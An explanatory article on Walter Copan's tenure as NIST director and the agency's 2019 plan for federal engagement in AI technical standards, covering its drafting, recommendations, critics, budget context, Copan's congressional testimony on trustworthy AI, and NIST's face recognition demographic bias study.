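# Walter Copan and NIST's role in federal AI technical standards

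## Who is Walter Copan, and why was NIST asked for an AI standards plan?

Walter Copan is an American physical chemist who directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement and standards agency in the US Department of Commerce, from October 2017 to January 2021. In August 2019, NIST submitted *U.S. Leadership in AI* (2019), the first federal plan for taking part in writing technical standards for artificial intelligence (AI). President Donald Trump had ordered the plan six months earlier. It advised federal agencies on how to deal with the mostly private organisations that write standards, and did not bind companies or set rules for AI systems. The plan is also part of the early history of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from 2023 on managing the risks of AI.

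### Copan's career and priorities

Copan grew up in Cleveland, Ohio, and studied chemistry and music at Case Western Reserve University. In 1975 he joined Lubrizol, a maker of specialty chemicals, and stayed for 28 years, taking leave for a doctorate in physical chemistry that he finished in 1982. His doctoral research was on the biochemistry of human vision. At Lubrizol he moved from the laboratory into managing research in the United States and Britain, and then into venture capital, mergers and patents. "I am first and foremost a scientist," he told senators in his *Statement of Walter G. Copan* (2017), adding that he was also a businessman, an entrepreneur and an investor.

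Copan spent much of his later career in technology transfer, which moves inventions from publicly funded laboratories to companies that can sell them. *NIST Director Nominee Discusses His Vision for the Agency* (Ambrose, 2017), written for the American Institute of Physics, reports that he was a licensing executive at the Department of Energy's National Renewable Energy Laboratory from 2003 to 2005 and ran commercialisation and partnerships at the department's Brookhaven National Laboratory from 2010 to 2013. At Brookhaven he led the design of the Agreement for Commercializing Technology, a contract that let the laboratories negotiate terms that suited companies better. He told Ambrose it was the department's first new transfer mechanism in more than 25 years.

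Trump nominated Copan on 12 September 2017. *NIST Director and NOAA Deputy Administrator Nominees Set to Sail Through Senate* (Ambrose, 2017) reports that he met no opposition at his hearing two weeks later. The Senate confirmed him on 5 October. At the hearing, John Thune, the committee's chairman, asked what NIST's most important contributions were. Copan named the Cybersecurity Framework, a voluntary guide that NIST had written to help organisations manage the risk of cyberattacks. He also promised a "special focus" on technology transfer, citing his own background (U.S. Senate, 2019).

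Cybersecurity is less directly linked to Copan's career, but I think there is still a link, because he wanted roughly the same thing for the framework that a licensing executive wants for an invention.

 He told Ambrose that the development work had gone well and that NIST should now see to "broad implementation, deployment, quality assessment".

Once in office, Copan acted first on technology transfer. *Sweeping Review of Technology Transfer Laws Among Top Priorities* (Ambrose, 2018) described a plan for NIST to lead a review of the main federal technology transfer laws, including the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980, which lets universities and small businesses keep the patents on their federally funded inventions. Copan called the review "Return on Investment". The name fit his earlier argument that Congress would be more receptive to a director who spoke the language of industry and finance. It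 also fit the budget debate, because the Trump administration had proposed cutting NIST's core research by 13 percent and its industrial services by 86 percent.

At a forum in December 2017, Copan named AI as one of several technology priorities, but he dwelt on quantum science, where Chinese advances worried him. NIST's *Minutes of the February 7, 2018 Meeting* (2018), a record of its outside advisory committee, list his priorities as cybersecurity, advanced manufacturing, the technology transfer review and a drive for unity within the agency. AI appears in a separate list of technical priorities from NIST's strategic planning, along with quantum science, the bioeconomy and the internet of things. So NIST had an interest in AI before the White House asked for a standards plan, but there is little sign that AI standards were a personal cause of the new director.

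Copan, a political appointee, left office on 20 January 2021, the day the administration changed. That July he became vice president for research and technology transfer at the Colorado School of Mines. In January 2026 he announced that he would step down at the end of February.

### How a voluntary standard becomes binding

NIST, founded in 1901, is the national measurement institute of the United States. It runs laboratories, develops tests and reference data, publishes guidance and sends experts to standards committees. It is not a regulator, so it cannot order a company to test a product or fine one that refuses. The Standards Portal, a guide to the US standards system, explains that NIST also has no control or oversight over the standards work of other federal agencies. According to NIST's *Key Federal Law and Policy Documents*, its role is instead to guide agencies, coordinate their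 work and report on it every year to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office.

The standards in NIST's 2019 plan are documents, unlike the physical measurement standards for which the agency is also known. Under the international definition that the plan uses, a standard sets common rules, guidelines or characteristics for an activity or its results. Its drafters must reach consensus on the text, and a recognised organisation must approve it. A standard might define technical terms, or it might specify how to measure a system's accuracy so that two buyers who test the same product get comparable results.

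In the United States, private organisations lead the development of technical standards. A standards body, such as the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), brings together companies, researchers, users and officials, who negotiate a text until they reach general agreement. Federal agencies take part as one interested party among others, putting forward requirements and lending technical experts. Once a standard exists, they can write it into a regulation or cite it when they buy something.

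Congress required this approach in section 12(d) of the *National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995*. Under the act, agencies "shall use" standards from voluntary consensus bodies to carry out their policies. They must also consult those bodies, and take part in their work when this serves the public interest and fits the agency's mission and budget. An agency may use another standard if compliance would be unlawful or impractical, but its head must then send OMB an explanation.

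Before the act, OMB had already set out this policy in Circular A-119, an instruction to federal agencies. OMB describes the act as establishing the circular's existing policies in law. The revision in force in 2019 took effect in January 2016 (OMB, 2016). The circular favors private standards largely for economic reasons: the government saves the cost of writing its own, suppliers face fewer special requirements, and agencies can draw on expertise they lack. NIST's *Twenty-Eighth Annual Report on Federal Agency Use of Voluntary Consensus Standards* (2025) is still based on the same act and circular.

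A voluntary standard obliges nobody by itself, but a contract or regulation can make it binding. For example, NIST developed tests that measure what robots for searching collapsed buildings can do, and at the time of the 2019 plan ASTM International, a private standards body, was turning them into standards. If a fire department's purchase contract requires a robot to reach a certain score on these tests, the supplier has to meet the standard or break the contract. A regulator can make a standard binding on a whole industry by naming it in a rule, which lawyers call incorporation by reference. According to the Yale Journal on Regulation, federal policy recommends that an agency doing this explain what it has incorporated, how people can get access to it and how it serves the aim of the rule.

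NIST has no regulatory power, but its experts can influence rules indirectly by helping a committee draft a test that others may later make compulsory. The committee may not accept NIST's proposal, though, and regulators and buyers may ignore the finished standard.

### What Executive Order 13859 required

Trump signed *Executive Order 13859*, on maintaining American leadership in AI, on 11 February 2019. It set up the American AI Initiative, a government-wide strategy that covered research spending, federal data, computing power and training as well as standards. The order called for the United States to drive the development of standards, partly for commercial reasons, so that new AI industries could form and existing industries could adopt the technology. Standards were also meant to make AI systems less vulnerable to attack and to reflect federal priorities for "innovation, public trust,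 and public confidence", which the government was to promote through international standards.

Section 6(d) turned this into a task. Within 180 days, by 10 August 2019, the Secretary of Commerce had to issue, "through the Director" of NIST, a plan for federal engagement in developing standards and related tools. The purpose was to support "reliable, robust, and trustworthy systems that use AI technologies". NIST was to lead the drafting and to consult companies, universities and other groups outside government. The order also fixed what the plan had to contain:

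- the federal government's priority needs for AI standards;
- the standards bodies that agencies should seek to join, with a view to American technical leadership;
- the opportunities for that leadership and the obstacles to it.

The order required the plan to be consistent with Circular A-119, which in effect ruled out having the government write AI standards by itself. NIST could still recommend that agencies do more within the private-sector system.

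The same section of the order dealt with regulation separately, directing OMB to prepare a memorandum for agencies on how to approach AI in the sectors they oversee, including ways to reduce barriers to its use. The order gave NIST no new authority over companies or other agencies and no money for the task, since everything in it was subject to existing law and available appropriations. It gives no reason for choosing NIST. The most likely one is that Congress had already given the agency the job of coordinating federal standards work, a role no other agency had.

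### How NIST drafted the plan

NIST published a request for information on 1 May 2019, more than eleven weeks into the 180 days. It listed 18 topics, including existing standards and the areas where the United States was lagging. One topic was whether the government's usual approach, which emphasizes private leadership, was adequate for AI. NIST asked for answers by 31 May, then extended the deadline to 10 June because several interested parties had trouble meeting it. It received 97 comments.

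The workshop took place on 30 May at NIST's campus in Gaithersburg, Maryland, before the comment period had closed. About 215 people attended in person and another 210 followed the webcast. Copan gave the opening remarks, which were scheduled for ten minutes. A panel then discussed what should come next in AI standards, with speakers from Microsoft, Nvidia, the White House and the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. Participants then split into working groups. In the afternoon, officials from the Department of Transportation, the Food and Drug Administration and the Department of Health and Human Services joined two IBM speakers on a panel about what agencies needed. Universities and non-profits attended the workshop, but neither panel included an academic or a civil liberties group.

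NIST released a draft on 2 July, after other agencies had reviewed it, and gave the public only 17 days, until 19 July, to respond. More than 40 organisations from industry, academia and government sent comments, according to NIST's *Plan Outlines Priorities for Federal Agency Engagement in AI Standards Development* (2019), the press release for the final version. NIST submitted the plan on 9 August, one day before the deadline, and announced it publicly on 12 August.

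The plan's title page lists no authors, but NIST's publication record lists Elham Tabassi, Lisa Carnahan, Michael Hogan and Matthew Heyman. Tabassi, then acting chief of staff of NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, was also the contact for the request for information and opened the workshop. Kevin Kimball, NIST's chief of staff, signed the request. Copan's name appears only once in the appendices on how NIST prepared the plan, in the workshop agenda.

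As NIST's director, Copan was responsible for the plan, but that does not make him its author. BioHealth Capital's *Dr. Walter G. Copan*, a biographical note from his time in office, describes the job as "high-level oversight and direction". His office handled the executive order, his agency supplied the people and the time, and he was accountable for the result. He recommended the plan to the public as a path to standards that were "flexible and inclusive". The Senate Commerce Committee's *Industries of the Future* (2023) records the hearing of 15 January 2020, where Copan was a witness and Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief technology officer, presented the plan as a product of the American AI Initiative. The plan's wording is therefore good evidence of what NIST recommended as an institution, but Copan's speeches and testimony are a better source for his own views on AI.

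## What did the 2019 plan tell federal agencies to do?

In the plan, NIST asked federal agencies to identify the AI standards they needed and to help private standards bodies write them. Where the science was too weak to support a standard, NIST asked for research first.

### Nine areas of standards

NIST sorted AI standards into nine areas: concepts and terminology, data and knowledge, human interaction, metrics, networking, performance testing and reporting, safety, risk management, and trustworthiness. A table shows that every area had some standards available and others in development, except trustworthiness, where standards were only in development because no standards body had yet approved one.

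The table makes the field look more mature than it was, because "Available" could mean a standard for another technology that also applied to AI. NIST's example for risk management is an information security standard, and its example for networking covers wireless communication in vehicles. In a comment on the draft, Clouse (2019) warned that the label might make further work look like a low priority, and suggested "Related Standards Available?" instead. NIST kept the label, but the plan's text describes standards for safety, risk management and parts of trustworthiness, such as explainability, as in their "formative stages" and in need of research.

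The plan has two lists of the properties that make AI trustworthy. The main list includes accuracy, explainability, resiliency, safety, reliability, objectivity and security, and a box elsewhere in the plan adds accountability. Both lists leave out privacy and robustness, which were in the draft. In a joint comment, the Center for the Governance of AI, Future of Life Institute and Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity (2019), three groups that study the risks of new technology, asked NIST to add fairness and accountability, but neither list mentions fairness. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *NIST’s Plan for Federal AI Standards Points to Industry Involvement* (2019), thought that "objectivity" was meant to cover bias. The wording matters because committees need a definition of each property before they can write a test for it.

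NIST also wanted tools to go with the standards:

- data sets in standard formats, for training and testing systems;
- ways to represent knowledge and reasoning in AI systems;
- documented use cases, including the practical effects on the people concerned;
- testing methods, which set out how to run an evaluation;
- metrics, which turn a property such as reliability into a number;
- benchmarks and challenge problems, which let developers compare systems on the same task;
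- testbeds, where researchers can experiment with real operational data;
- auditing tools, which record what a system did so that an examiner can compare its predicted results with its actual ones.

NIST cited its own Text Retrieval Conference as a model. The conference is a series of shared tests for search technology that began in 1992 and has attracted more than 250 groups. NIST conceded that its existing tests each covered a single domain. The plan does not specify which tools should come first. The software trade association SIIA (2019), which otherwise liked the draft, wanted NIST to start with tools for auditing high-stakes decisions, such as credit scoring and hiring.

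### How an agency should take part

NIST advised agencies to favour standards work that is open, reaches decisions by general agreement and includes people from outside engineering, such as ethicists, economists and lawyers. The resulting standards should not act as trade barriers or lock buyers into one product. An agency could then get involved at one of four levels:

- **Monitoring:** following the work of a standards body.
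- **Participating:** commenting on important drafts, and perhaps observing a committee.
- **Influencing:** building relationships with the main companies and foreign participants, and offering them expertise.
- **Leading:** convening a group, editing a standard or sitting on a standards body's board.

NIST advised agencies to get involved early, when a committee chooses its leaders and decides what its standard will cover. It did not explain which level of involvement suits which kind of standard.

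The plan also sets out five practical steps. Suppose an agency that pays disability benefits wants to buy software that reads claims and flags the urgent ones.

1. **Identify how AI can serve the agency's mission.** The software could get money sooner to people who urgently need it.
2. **Know the existing law and policy on standards.** Staff read Circular A-119 and learn that they should normally use voluntary consensus standards.
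3. **Find out which standards exist and which are missing.** Staff find published standards for privacy and information security. On bias, they find only unfinished projects at IEEE and at SC 42, the joint subcommittee on AI of two international standards bodies, ISO and IEC.
4. **Use appropriate standards where they exist.** The agency writes the privacy and security standards into its contract.
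5. **Help to develop the rest.** The agency asks whether other agencies have the same need, chooses to participate rather than lead, and trains an employee to comment on IEEE's draft on algorithmic bias.

The agency still has no agreed test of whether the software overlooks urgent claims from some groups of people. It can write its own test, put off the purchase or accept the risk. Microsoft (2019) said in its comments on the draft that buyers in a young market may find no standards on which to base a purchase. NIST advised flexibility in choosing standards for procurement, which allows the agency to go ahead but does not help anyone judge the software.

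Many agencies were not yet ready for even the first step. NIST wrote that an agency must know what it needs before it can make good use of standards work, and described only "several" departments and agencies as further along than most. Its examples included the Department of Transportation, which had published a report on automated vehicles, and the Food and Drug Administration, which had proposed a way to regulate medical software that changes as it learns.

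### The four recommendations

The plan ends with four recommendations to the federal government as a whole.

| Recommendation | Main actions | Suggested leads |
|---|---|---|
| Improve knowledge and coordination | Appoint a standards coordinator; reuse existing standards; train staff and give them a career path | OMB for compliance with standards policy; Commerce and the Office of Personnel Management for careers |
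| Research trustworthiness | Develop metrics and data sets; study how to manage risk | Commerce, the National Science Foundation and other research funders |
| Expand public-private partnerships | Join more standards work; open up government data; support benchmarks | Commerce for benchmarks; the National Science Foundation and Commerce for research on social and ethical questions |
| Engage internationally | Promote US priorities; exchange information with like-minded countries; track foreign strategies | Commerce, State and Justice for the exchange and the tracking |

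These recommendations contain 18 actions, none with a deadline. Ten have a suggested lead, and the Department of Commerce is among the leads for eight of them. Since NIST led the department's work on the plan, it was largely assigning tasks to itself. For most of the other actions, NIST asked every agency with an interest in AI to consider what it could contribute.

The career path recommendation seems to have come from a single official. Bright (2019), a Food and Drug Administration employee, suggested a "clear career development and promotion path" for people who work on standards, and the final recommendation uses almost the same sentence. It addressed the problem that committee work takes staff away from the tasks their own agency usually rewards.

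### Timing and ethics

NIST argued that a standard can hinder innovation by coming too early or too late. If a committee acts before engineers understand a technology, its requirements may not fit the technology or may steer developers towards a poor design. If it waits too long, companies will already have built products and infrastructure around incompatible methods, and the dominant firms will have little reason to change.

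To reduce the first risk, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET, 2019), a think tank at Georgetown University, proposed standards that set the result a system must achieve and leave the method open. Such performance-based standards remain usable when the method changes. NIST preferred them in the final plan, but did not add them to the passage on timing, where CSET had asked for them. They solve only part of the problem, because a required result needs a metric, and metrics also become outdated. Microsoft warned that a metric written into a standard stays fixed while the technology changes. Performance-based standards also helped least with trustworthiness, because researchers did not yet know how to measure many of its properties.

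The people NIST consulted broadly agreed that standards should take account of ethical and social questions, but NIST wrote that "it is not clear how that should be done" and doubted that the science was ready. It found some consensus that the place of ethics in a standard should depend on the risk to people, that standards for handling personal data should cover privacy, and that standards should help AI systems work safely and securely throughout their life cycles.

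NIST changed some of this text after outside comments. The three groups proposed the point about life cycles, and NIST adopted it word for word. The groups also objected to tying ethics to risk, since readers might conclude that a low-risk system needs no ethical thought. SIIA supported the link, and NIST kept it. Microsoft argued that specialists in law and ethics should deal with these questions, rather than engineers on technical committees, and the final plan includes a sentence to that effect.

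The most important dispute was over who decides which risks are acceptable. The draft left the decision to the owners of AI systems. The three groups wanted NIST to delete that sentence, because owners do not bear all the harm their systems cause and already have to follow regulations. NIST instead gave the decision to "system owners and users", within existing regulations and policies. The change addressed the objection about regulations but not the one about harm. In the hypothetical benefits agency, the software company owns the system and the agency uses it, so the claimants would still have no say in the decision.

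### International competition over standards

NIST wrote in the plan that some governments manage standards centrally and use them to support their own industries, but it did not name any. Copan had been more direct on 9 April 2019, when he testified on NIST's budget to a House subcommittee. The transcript is in the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *A Review of the National Institute of Standards and Technology* (2019). Copan told members that the world was seeing, for the first time, a "highly organized international competition" over standards. He said other countries were seeking to lead committees and dominate those that mattered to their national interests. Later in the hearing, he said China was working in a highly organised way to gain a strategic advantage for its companies.

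Copan thought the American system made it harder to respond. NIST could coordinate a common position among federal agencies, but it had no such power over companies. He said that each firm in a free market negotiates for its own strategic goals, and that getting firms to "speak together with one voice" was sometimes a challenge. He wanted American industry to participate fully in standards work, as his technology transfer review had also recommended. More Americans would then take part, though they might still disagree with each other.

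Copan gave the subcommittee no figures and no example of a foreign government dominating an AI committee. The most specific case at the hearing concerned 5G mobile networks. Representative Anthony Gonzalez asked how NIST would prevent the United States from getting locked into a Chinese standard. NIST's *A Report to Congress*, from March 2022, describes a year-long study, not yet begun, of China's role in standards bodies. Copan may well have been right, but NIST does not seem to have measured China's influence while he was director. The concern persists in slides by NIST (2026), which list leadership in global AI standards among the agency's priorities, partly to counter "adversaries’ growing influence".

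Much of the international work on AI standards took place in SC 42, which ISO and IEC had created in October 2017, the month Copan took office. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which coordinates the private US standards system, called SC 42 "first-of-its-kind" because it covers the whole field of AI, and welcomed the plan's attention to it. In written testimony to the Senate Commerce Committee in January 2020, Copan reported that twelve NIST experts were involved in SC 42 and that NIST convened its work on big data. The advisory group that prepares the American position for SC 42 came closest to the single voice Copan wanted. In that group, NIST worked with Google, Intel, Microsoft, Oracle and others.

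SC 42's work was most advanced on big data, the area that NIST led. The plan lists three documents that the subcommittee had published by August 2019, and all three are about big data. Its projects on AI terminology, bias, trustworthiness and risk management, which included the subjects that the plan treated as most urgent for research, were still proposals or early drafts.

NIST's staff also took part in more than a dozen other AI standards activities, at IEEE and elsewhere, on subjects including robotics, personal data and algorithmic bias. In 2016, IEEE had begun a series of standards on AI ethics. The plan lists 15 projects in the series, from transparency to children's data, and describes all of them as still in development.

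### Criticism of the plan

NIST's *Public Comments* (2019) lists mostly companies, trade associations and government offices as commenters on the draft. The privacy group EPIC is not listed, but EPIC's *NIST Publishes Plan For AI Technical Standards* reports that the group filed comments urging the United States to adopt two sets of AI principles, one of them from the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. The United States had already endorsed the OECD's principles, and NIST cited them as the kind of agreement that could lead to standards. On LessWrong, a forum where many people discuss AI safety, the post *NIST draft plan for AI standards development* encouraged readers to send comments about safety and called the draft an early phase of "the regulatory process", which overstated the draft's force because NIST could not regulate anyone.

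One criticism was that the plan does not tell agencies which standards bodies to join, although the executive order had asked for this. NIST listed what many bodies were doing but wrote that it "intentionally" did not single any out, because federal policy leaves the choice to each agency and new standards projects were appearing all the time. Inside Global Tech (2019), a legal blog, wrote that the plan "refrains from making specific recommendations to agencies".

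NIST's reasons justify not naming one body for the whole government, but they don't explain why it could not name a few for common needs, such as SC 42 for terminology. CSET had asked NIST to name priority venues or, failing that, to set out a process or timetable for choosing them. The final plan does neither, beyond its general criteria for good standards work, so an agency with little expertise got a long list of committees and not much help choosing among them.

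Another objection was that companies will not write all the standards the public needs. CSET argued that firms rushing to sell AI products may neglect safety, and that few will pay for expensive research with uncertain results. It pointed to MLPerf, an early set of industry benchmarks that dealt mainly with things like training performance rather than safety. Wiley Rein's lawyers saw this reliance on industry as an opportunity for their clients and advised businesses to tell agencies their priorities.

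Federal policy left NIST little choice but to rely on private standards bodies. The plan does give the government a role in the neglected areas by recommending federal research on trustworthiness and risk management, which is a good approach if the research is funded. CSET asked NIST to explain how it would fund and coordinate the work, and proposed a national AI testbed where researchers could share sensitive data and tools. The final plan recommends testbeds in general but does not include a national one or a budget.

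NIST could not have promised money that Congress had not approved. But the White House was also trying to shrink the agency that was supposed to lead much of the work. The administration requested $686.8 million for NIST in the 2020 financial year, a cut of about $300 million. Haley Stevens, the Democrat who chaired the April hearing, said that 400 staff would lose their jobs, including 17 percent of NIST's scientists and engineers. *A Review of the National Institute of Standards and Technology*, Copan's written testimony, attributes $140 million of the cut to ending federal support for centres that advise small manufacturers, so not all of it would have fallen on research.

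AI was one of the few areas to gain in the budget request, which included an extra $8 million to help people train, test and compare AI systems and to support NIST's leadership on standards. However, the money was in a budget line for communications, networks and data systems that, according to Stevens, was to shrink by 41.2 percent overall. Standards work also depends on people with other skills, whom more money for AI would not have replaced. A committee on medical AI or robots, for example, needs experts in medical measurement or robotics.

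Eddie Bernice Johnson, who chaired the full committee, made a similar point. She said NIST had been unable to contribute to international discussions on new technologies during the previous winter's 35-day government shutdown, and that the experts who took part in those discussions would now lose their jobs under the budget. She asked Copan how the cut would affect American leadership in international standards. He replied that NIST would "do the very best it can" with whatever money it received, then discussed the agency's failing water and electrical systems. FedScoop's *Lawmakers question proposed budget cuts, layoffs at NIST* reported his reply, which included no estimate of the effect on standards.

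As a member of the administration, Copan had little freedom to criticise its budget. He told the subcommittee that he did not fully know how the White House had drawn it up, and he praised several of the programmes that the budget would end. Representative Bill Foster told him, "I can read between the lines of what you're saying". Republicans on the committee pointed out that Congress, not the president, would set the final amount. Four months later, in NIST's announcement of the finished plan, Copan named "investing in research" as one way the government could keep the United States ahead in AI.

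## What did Copan mean by trustworthy AI, and how did NIST try to measure it?

Copan argued to Congress that people and companies will not adopt AI widely unless they trust it, and that measurement can give them grounds for trust. He made the second point at the April 2019 budget hearing before the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology. He opened with a line from Grace Hopper, the naval officer and computing pioneer: "One accurate measurement is worth a thousand expert opinions." He later spoke of "using measurements to assure the trustworthiness of artificial intelligence systems".

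In his prepared statement to the Senate Commerce Committee in January 2020, Copan wrote that NIST's methods and standards could provide the confidence "essential for adoption" of AI. He expected new research and "an expanded commercial marketplace" to follow.

Copan used "trust" and "trustworthiness" interchangeably, but trust is an attitude people have towards a system, while trustworthiness depends on how the system behaves. An accurate measurement will sometimes lower trust by showing that a system is worse than its buyers thought. Copan presented measurement mainly as a way to build confidence, but a month before he addressed the Senate, NIST had published a study that lowered confidence in face recognition.

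### Three strands of work

Copan divided NIST's AI work into three strands. One was research on trustworthiness, in which NIST was looking for ways to define and measure accuracy, reliability, privacy, robustness and explainability. The list again included privacy and robustness, which NIST had left out of the 2019 plan five months earlier. The projects included a draft glossary of attacks on machine learning, a planned testbed for finding weaknesses in AI systems, and a workshop on bias in face and speech recognition.

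In the second strand, NIST's scientists used AI in their own research. For example, they had built a database of more than 30,000 materials to train systems that help design new ones. This work was mostly about productivity, but one project also tested whether AI could be trusted. NIST's analysts rate the severity of software flaws by hand, and the agency was training commercial AI tools to do the same so it could compare their ratings with the analysts' ratings.

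The third strand was standards, where Copan could report some progress. The 2019 plan had recommended a federal coordinator for AI standards, and in October 2019 an interagency subcommittee gave the role to a NIST employee.

In written answers to senators, printed with the Senate Commerce Committee hearing, Copan explained how measurement was supposed to work in practice. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, asked how the government could keep AI from harming disadvantaged groups, and gave criminal sentencing as an example. Copan proposed three kinds of tools: checks that training and test data are balanced, methods that show which factors led to a decision, and mathematical measures of bias. He did not say how much bias would be too much or whether courts should use such software at all, and measurement alone can't settle those questions.

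Senator Roy Blunt asked whether NIST would write a voluntary framework for AI trustworthiness, like its Cybersecurity Framework. In April 2019 Copan had praised frameworks for helping companies manage risk without a "checkbox kind of mindset", but he told Blunt that one for AI "may be premature". The cybersecurity and privacy frameworks had relied on mature technology and broad expertise, which AI did not yet have. NIST would develop measurements first and hold workshops on a risk management approach.

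These answers are better evidence of NIST's position than of Copan's personal views. They read like agency text, and his replies to Blunt and Cantwell on ethics share a long passage almost word for word.

He took the same position at a House hearing on 11 March 2020. Nextgov's *NIST Works on the Industries of the Future in Buildings from the Past* (2020) quotes him as saying that there was "much work to be done" on tools that give insight into AI programs. He also wanted standards that would let the United States lead in using AI "in a trustworthy and ethical manner". The White House had proposed doubling NIST's AI funding while cutting the agency's total budget from more than $1 billion to $738 million. Copan also said that day that other players had "weaponized" standardisation, but he was answering a question about China and 5G, not AI.

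### Deepfakes, and the risks Copan did not discuss

At the January hearing, Cantwell pressed the witnesses on deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video made with AI. Researchers at the University of Washington had told her that AI might one day make them impossible to detect. Copan replied that the country needed principles for the correct use of AI, and tools and standards to support them. He pointed to NIST's reports on adversarial machine learning and to the FarSAIT research programme, which he said was working on "early assessment" of the threat.

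Adversarial machine learning is only loosely connected to her question. The field studies attacks that fool or corrupt an AI system, whereas a deepfake usually has to fool a person. The two overlap when someone alters a fake so that an automated detector misses it. Copan did not explain the connection or describe a detection method that worked.

Cantwell then asked whether he worried that a deepfake could already set off an international incident. He answered that good policy needs data, and that NIST's mission was to provide the tools, standards and measurements behind it. He did not say how likely such an incident was.

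Copan's concerns covered bias, unexplained decisions, privacy, unreliable systems, attacks on AI and, when a senator raised them, deepfakes. He did not mention loss of human control over advanced AI in his prepared AI testimony, his replies to Cantwell and Senator Ted Cruz, or his written answers. He did not mention job losses there either, although Cantwell did in the preamble to her written questions. Blunt's preamble referred to keeping humans "in the loop", but Copan's answers did not address this.

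The idea of losing control of AI was already known in Washington. In a letter to the committee for the same hearing, the privacy group EPIC (2020) recommended guidelines that would oblige an institution to shut down an AI system once human control "is no longer possible". Copan didn't mention this risk, but that doesn't show he thought it was small. NIST mostly tested existing products, one property at a time, and nobody had an accepted test for loss of control. Still, a programme that starts from what it can already measure will tend to leave out dangers that nobody can measure yet.

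### The face recognition study

NIST had tested face recognition software for years before Copan arrived, so it could measure bias there far better than in most kinds of AI. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka's *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (2019) tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The photographs came from US government collections: police mugshots, applications for immigration benefits, visa applications and border crossings. The mugshot records listed race, but the other collections gave only country of birth, which the researchers used as a rough substitute.

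The algorithms did two kinds of matching. One-to-one matching compares two photographs to check whether they show the same person, as when a passport gate verifies a traveller's identity. One-to-many matching searches a database for a face, as when police look for an unknown suspect among old mugshots.

Either job can produce two kinds of error. A false positive links photographs of two different people, and a false negative fails to link two photographs of the same person. The operator sets a threshold for how similar two faces must be to count as a match. A stricter threshold produces fewer false positives but more false negatives.

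Grother and colleagues found the largest differences in false positives, where rates often varied between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. False negative rates often varied by a factor of less than three. The pattern also depended on the photographs:

- **Race and birthplace:** In the immigration photographs, false positives were most common for people born in East Asia and in West and East Africa, and least common for people born in Eastern Europe. In the US mugshots, American Indians had the highest rates, and the rates for Black and Asian people were also raised.
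- **Sex:** Women had more false positives than men, but the gap was smaller than the one for race.
- **Age:** Children and elderly people had more false positives than middle-aged adults.
- **False negatives:** In the mugshots, these were more common for Asian people and American Indians. In the poorer-quality border photographs, they were generally more common for people born in Africa and the Caribbean.

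Error rates also varied with where the developer was based. Several algorithms from China had low false positive rates for East Asian faces, the reverse of the usual pattern. This suggests that the faces used in training affect who gets misidentified, and that the problem is at least partly fixable. But the study did not test the cause, because NIST examined finished products and did not know what data they were trained on.

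The one-to-many results for false positives came from a single FBI collection of 1.6 million mugshots. *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition* (Price, 2019) highlighted the higher rate of false positives for African American women, which matters because a wrong match in a police search can lead to a false accusation. Not every algorithm had this problem, and the most equitable ones were also among the most accurate.

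### What a hundredfold difference means

Suppose an algorithm wrongly matches two different people from group A once in 100,000 comparisons, and two different people from group B once in 1,000, a rate a hundred times higher. If impostors from each group make 100,000 attempts to pass as another member of their group, the software will accept about one attempt from group A and about 100 from group B.

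A higher false positive rate harms the rightful owner of the phone or passport by making it easier for someone else of the same group to get in, not by locking the owner out.

Searches shift the harm to the person who is wrongly matched. Suppose police search a database of 10,000 people from the suspect's own group, and the suspect is not in it. If the software makes 10,000 separate comparisons at the rates above, it will return an average of 0.1 false matches for a suspect from group A and 10 for one from group B. The chance of at least one false match is about 10 percent for group A and almost 100 percent for group B. Real search software often works differently, and some of the algorithms NIST tested had much more even false positive rates across groups.

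The ratio also doesn't show how common the errors are. If the two rates were one in 100 million and one in a million, one would still be a hundred times the other, but 100,000 impostor attempts would probably produce no false match in either group. A buyer needs to know the actual rates, the threshold and the size of the database.

### The dispute over the results

Critics of face recognition took the study as official confirmation of their warnings. Bennie Thompson, who chaired the House Homeland Security Committee, wrote to the Department of Homeland Security asking it to assess whether it should stop using such algorithms. ExecutiveGov's *House Panel Asks DHS to Shed Light on Face Recognition Techs Accuracy* reported his letter and put the risk of misidentification for Asian and Black people at 10 to 100 times the risk for white people. That summary leaves out NIST's qualifications that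 the range applied to false positives and depended on the algorithm.

Thompson did not want a complete ban. He said that the technology could be valuable to homeland security, but that the department should resolve concerns about accuracy and privacy before using it more widely, according to SC Magazine's *Facial recognition tech questioned defended at House committee hearing*. The American Civil Liberties Union went further, arguing that even accurate face recognition would allow constant surveillance of people who are not suspected of anything. Testing error rates cannot settle that objection, and better results could strengthen it, because a more accurate tool is more useful for surveillance.

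The Security Industry Association (2020), a trade group, read the same data more favorably. It wrote that the technology performed "far more effectively" across racial groups than widely reported, and that some commentators had drawn misleading conclusions from a very technical document. It had a point about the best products, because NIST detected no difference in false positives between groups for some highly accurate search algorithms. But NIST did find differences in most of the algorithms it tested, and a police force or an airport may not have bought one of the best.

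On 15 January 2020, the day Copan appeared before the Senate, the House Oversight Committee held a hearing titled *Facial Recognition Technology (Part III)*. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that generally favours new technology, told members that newer algorithms were more accurate than older ones, according to ITIF's *Facial Surveillance Draws Bipartisan Concern in Congress* (2020). He was right, but this did not answer the complaint about unequal treatment, because if every group's error rate falls by half, the ratio between those rates stays the same.

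NIST took neither side. It said in its announcement of the study that accuracy depends on the algorithm, the application and the data, and in the study it advised owners to know their own algorithm and test it on their own images. Copan was just as cautious in the Senate. He gave the study one bullet point in his prepared statement, describing it as information on the "limitations and appropriate uses" of AI tools, and did not report any of its findings.

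NIST has continued to test new algorithms and publish their error rates by sex, age and region of birth. In 2022 it also published a report on how to summarize such differences in a single figure, which is difficult because the ratio between two error rates can be large even when both are tiny. A speaker at a House Science Committee hearing in the 2021–22 Congress said that accuracy across demographic groups had "improved dramatically". The later tests support this for overall error rates, but false match rates for many newer algorithms still vary widely between groups. The rates are often among the highest for older women born in West Africa and among the lowest for younger men born in Eastern Europe.

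The study gave critics, buyers and developers the same figures to argue from, and gave developers a public reason to improve. Copan had said measurement could do this, although the study did not make everyone more confident.

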